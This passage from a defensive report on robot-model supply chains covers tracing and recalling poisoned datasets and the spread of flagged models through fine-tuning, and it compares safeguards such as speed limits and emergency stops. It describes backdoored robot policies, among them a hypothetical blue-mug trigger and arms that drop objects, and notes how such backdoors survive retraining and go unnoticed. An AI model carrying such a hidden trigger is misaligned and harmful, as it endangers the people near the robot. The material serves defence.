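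Rahman and colleagues report that repeatable builds are so difficult in practice, even for ordinary software, that SLSA 1.0 dropped them as a requirement. Still, a determined software team can often make a build repeatable, whereas a robotics laboratory would usually have to slow down its training and use identical hardware to have a chance of reproducing a model.

### Dependencies, versions and advisories

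Software packages list the other packages they need. Cesarano and Monperrus used these lists to examine 48 open-source projects that could make up an AI system. The projects directly declared 4,664 dependencies, and automatically tracing those packages' own dependencies led to 11,508 packages in total. No tool can trace robot models this way, because many developers don't name the base model or the datasets.

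One model can also have several parents. A developer can average the weights of two checkpoints, and the result may inherit faults from both. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, so its parents are the larger model and the examples used to train it. A laboratory investigating a faulty robot policy would have to trace it back through all of its parents.

SLSA and in-toto, a related system for recording build steps, can both list many inputs to one step, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in claiming that these formats can't represent several parents. They are more convincing when they say that the parents often belong to different organisations with no agreed way to exchange records. A company may also have commercial reasons to hide which data it used.

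A package's version number identifies a particular release, and PyPI does not let anyone replace an uploaded file with another of the same name. A pinned revision on a model hub is just as exact. Package managers also check whether versions are compatible, but most model parts have no comparable check. An adapter, for example, works properly only with the base checkpoint it was trained on. If a user combines it with a newer base, the robot may keep running but reach slightly to the left of a cup. Incompatible software often stops with an error message, which is easier to notice.

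Programs such as pip-audit compare the packages on a computer with a database of advisories and warn about known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent warning for developers who load a flagged model. They propose adding one to the Hugging Face download function that many libraries share. This change could reach users of several frameworks, but it would need a public list of bad models and would miss copies already on a robot.

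### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how their flagged models spread through fine-tuning, using the hub's base-model labels to look for fine-tuned copies. Protect AI's security database had listed the flagged models by January 2026.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---:|
| Flagged models in the sample | 16,977 |
| Flagged models used as a base | 136 (0.8%) |
| Fine-tuned copies of those models | 419 |
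| Copies that were also flagged | 43 |
| Total downloads of the copies | 22,963 |

Most flagged models had no recorded copies, while a few had many. Ultralytics' own YOLO11 had 100, and three others had 50, 32 and 24, together almost half of the 419 copies. A warning about a few popular base models could therefore reach a large share of the affected developers.

The 43 flagged copies are about 10% of the total, but fine-tuning did not necessarily remove the problem from the rest. For instance, the hub had not scanned most copies of one popular text classifier. Only four of its 24 copies had changed to the safetensors format, and the rest still used the older format, which can run code. The study also relied on developers to name their base model, so the true number of copies is probably higher.

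The database in this study flags models for unsafe file formats and suspicious operations, so a flag does not establish that somebody sabotaged the model. The study did not cover data poisoning. The difference between malicious code and poisoning matters for robots because saving a model's weights as safetensors removes malicious pickle code but preserves a learned backdoor. The figures show how widely people reuse questionable models, but give little evidence of how many models inherit harmful behaviour.

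### Recalling a poisoned dataset

Suppose a laboratory trains a public base model on a pool containing the hobbyist's 50 episodes. Over the next year, 400 users fine-tune the model and publish the results, and other users fine-tune 100 of those checkpoints again. Someone finally watches one of the blue-mug episodes and realises that it is sabotage. The table compares the resulting recall with the withdrawal of a bad software package.

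| Step | Bad package | Poisoned dataset | Records that are often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | Find the malicious code | Watch the episodes, then test the models with and without the mug | Original instructions; objects used in earlier tests |
| Withdraw it | Remove the version from PyPI | Remove the dataset and every pooled or edited copy | Account names and revisions in the copies |
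| Find the users | Search lists of installed packages | Find models trained on the data, then their fine-tuned copies | Training lists; names of base models |
| Warn them | Publish an advisory that tools can read | Contact developers individually | Contact details; a common identifier for the model |
| Repair the product | Install a clean version | Retrain the base model and repeat each fine-tuning | Training settings; the users' own datasets |
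| Check the repair | Compare hashes and run tests | Repeat the tests with the mug in many scenes | Results from before the repair |

Finding the users could fail early. If the 400 users named their base model as often as the hub average of 29.6%, the laboratory could find about 118 of their checkpoints. To connect a checkpoint from the second round to the original model, both developers must have named their base. If a share $q$ of developers do so independently, the share of checkpoints someone can trace through $n$ rounds of fine-tuning is

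$$P_n = q^n$$

With $q=0.296$, this is 8.8% after two rounds, or about nine of the 100 later checkpoints. The real share may be higher, because the hub average includes models that have no base to name. But these calculations cover only public checkpoints, and a company that downloaded the model for its own robots may never have uploaded its version.

Image generators have already had a similar problem. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could automate the withdrawals because no software linked the dataset to all the models derived from it.

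Repairing a model also takes much more work than installing a new package. A software patch can change only a few lines, but if the laboratory removes the five bad episodes and retrains the base model, most of the model's weights will change slightly. Every user then has to repeat the fine-tuning and retest the robot's normal tasks. A user who kept only a small adapter can't safely attach it to the new base, and a user who deleted their training data may have nothing to retrain on.

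A backdoor can survive further training of the old checkpoint on clean data. The laboratory now knows the trigger from the recall, so it could try the TMT team's purification method, which requires a known trigger. The team has tested this method only in a simulator. The laboratory would also need to check the hobbyist's other uploads for a second trigger.

Until a repair is ready, a company that uses an affected checkpoint can stop the robots or return to an older policy from a different base model. The older policy is the better choice if the company has kept that policy's checkpoint and test results. Keeping blue mugs away from the robots would be a weak temporary measure, since a similar object might also activate the backdoor.

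### The case for ordinary defences first

A robot company with limited time could reasonably spend most of it on ordinary software security. The documented attacks through model hubs mostly use malicious code, and the attackers usually want passwords or computing power. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the February 2024 discovery of about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded. There is no comparable public record of backdoored robot policies.

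Basic precautions are also often missing. Nguyen and colleagues found 533 places in public code where a program opened a flagged model in a way that could run hidden code. In 261 of them, the developer had omitted or disabled one of the library's protections. Turning on those protections would probably reduce the current risk more than buying an experimental backdoor detector.

Ordinary defences also make poisoning harder. Protecting a contributor's hub token, for example, protects their datasets too. A company should therefore start with safe file formats, pinned packages, isolated computers and limited permissions.

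But the public record is biased towards attacks that people can notice. The Ultralytics miner used the whole processor, and the LiteLLM malware crashed a computer. A backdoored policy uses as much computing power as a clean one, so its owner would get no such warning.

Developers should keep training records even before there is clearer evidence of an attack. A software team can often rebuild an old package from its source, but a laboratory can't reconstruct a training history it never saved. Recording the dataset revisions and base checkpoint during training takes minutes. Testing for hidden triggers takes much more work, and a small company could reasonably postpone that testing until it uses robots where a failure would be dangerous.

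### Speed limits, force limits and emergency stops

Installing a clean version of a compromised robot model can't undo an injury it has already caused, whereas a user can replace a stolen password. Physical safeguards can limit harm from a backdoor that nobody has discovered. They also help with ordinary software faults and unintentional training errors.

A speed limit is especially valuable because the energy of a moving arm is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A slower arm also gives people more time to move away. However, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second still travels 25 centimetres if its operator takes one second to react. A speed limit also doesn't prevent slow movements that cause harm, such as tipping hot coffee over a customer.

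Force limits reduce crushing and hard impacts, but a force that is safe for an empty gripper may be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife. At the same force, a blade with a hundredth of a fingertip's contact area exerts a hundred times the pressure. Force limits also don't apply to falling objects, such as the parts that Zhang and colleagues' backdoored arms dropped.

An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger in time. In DropVLA, the gripper opened far faster than a person could press a button. Cutting the power can also create a new hazard, since a small hobby arm without brakes may drop under its own weight and a humanoid may fall over. A larger robot needs brakes or a controlled stopping procedure, which the company has to test with the robot carrying its normal load.

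A separate safety controller should enforce speed and force limits, because it can keep doing so even after an attacker takes over the main computer. A company can also reduce the possible harm by choosing the robot's tasks and surroundings carefully, for instance by giving a café robot unbreakable cups and keeping knives and hot drinks out of its reach.
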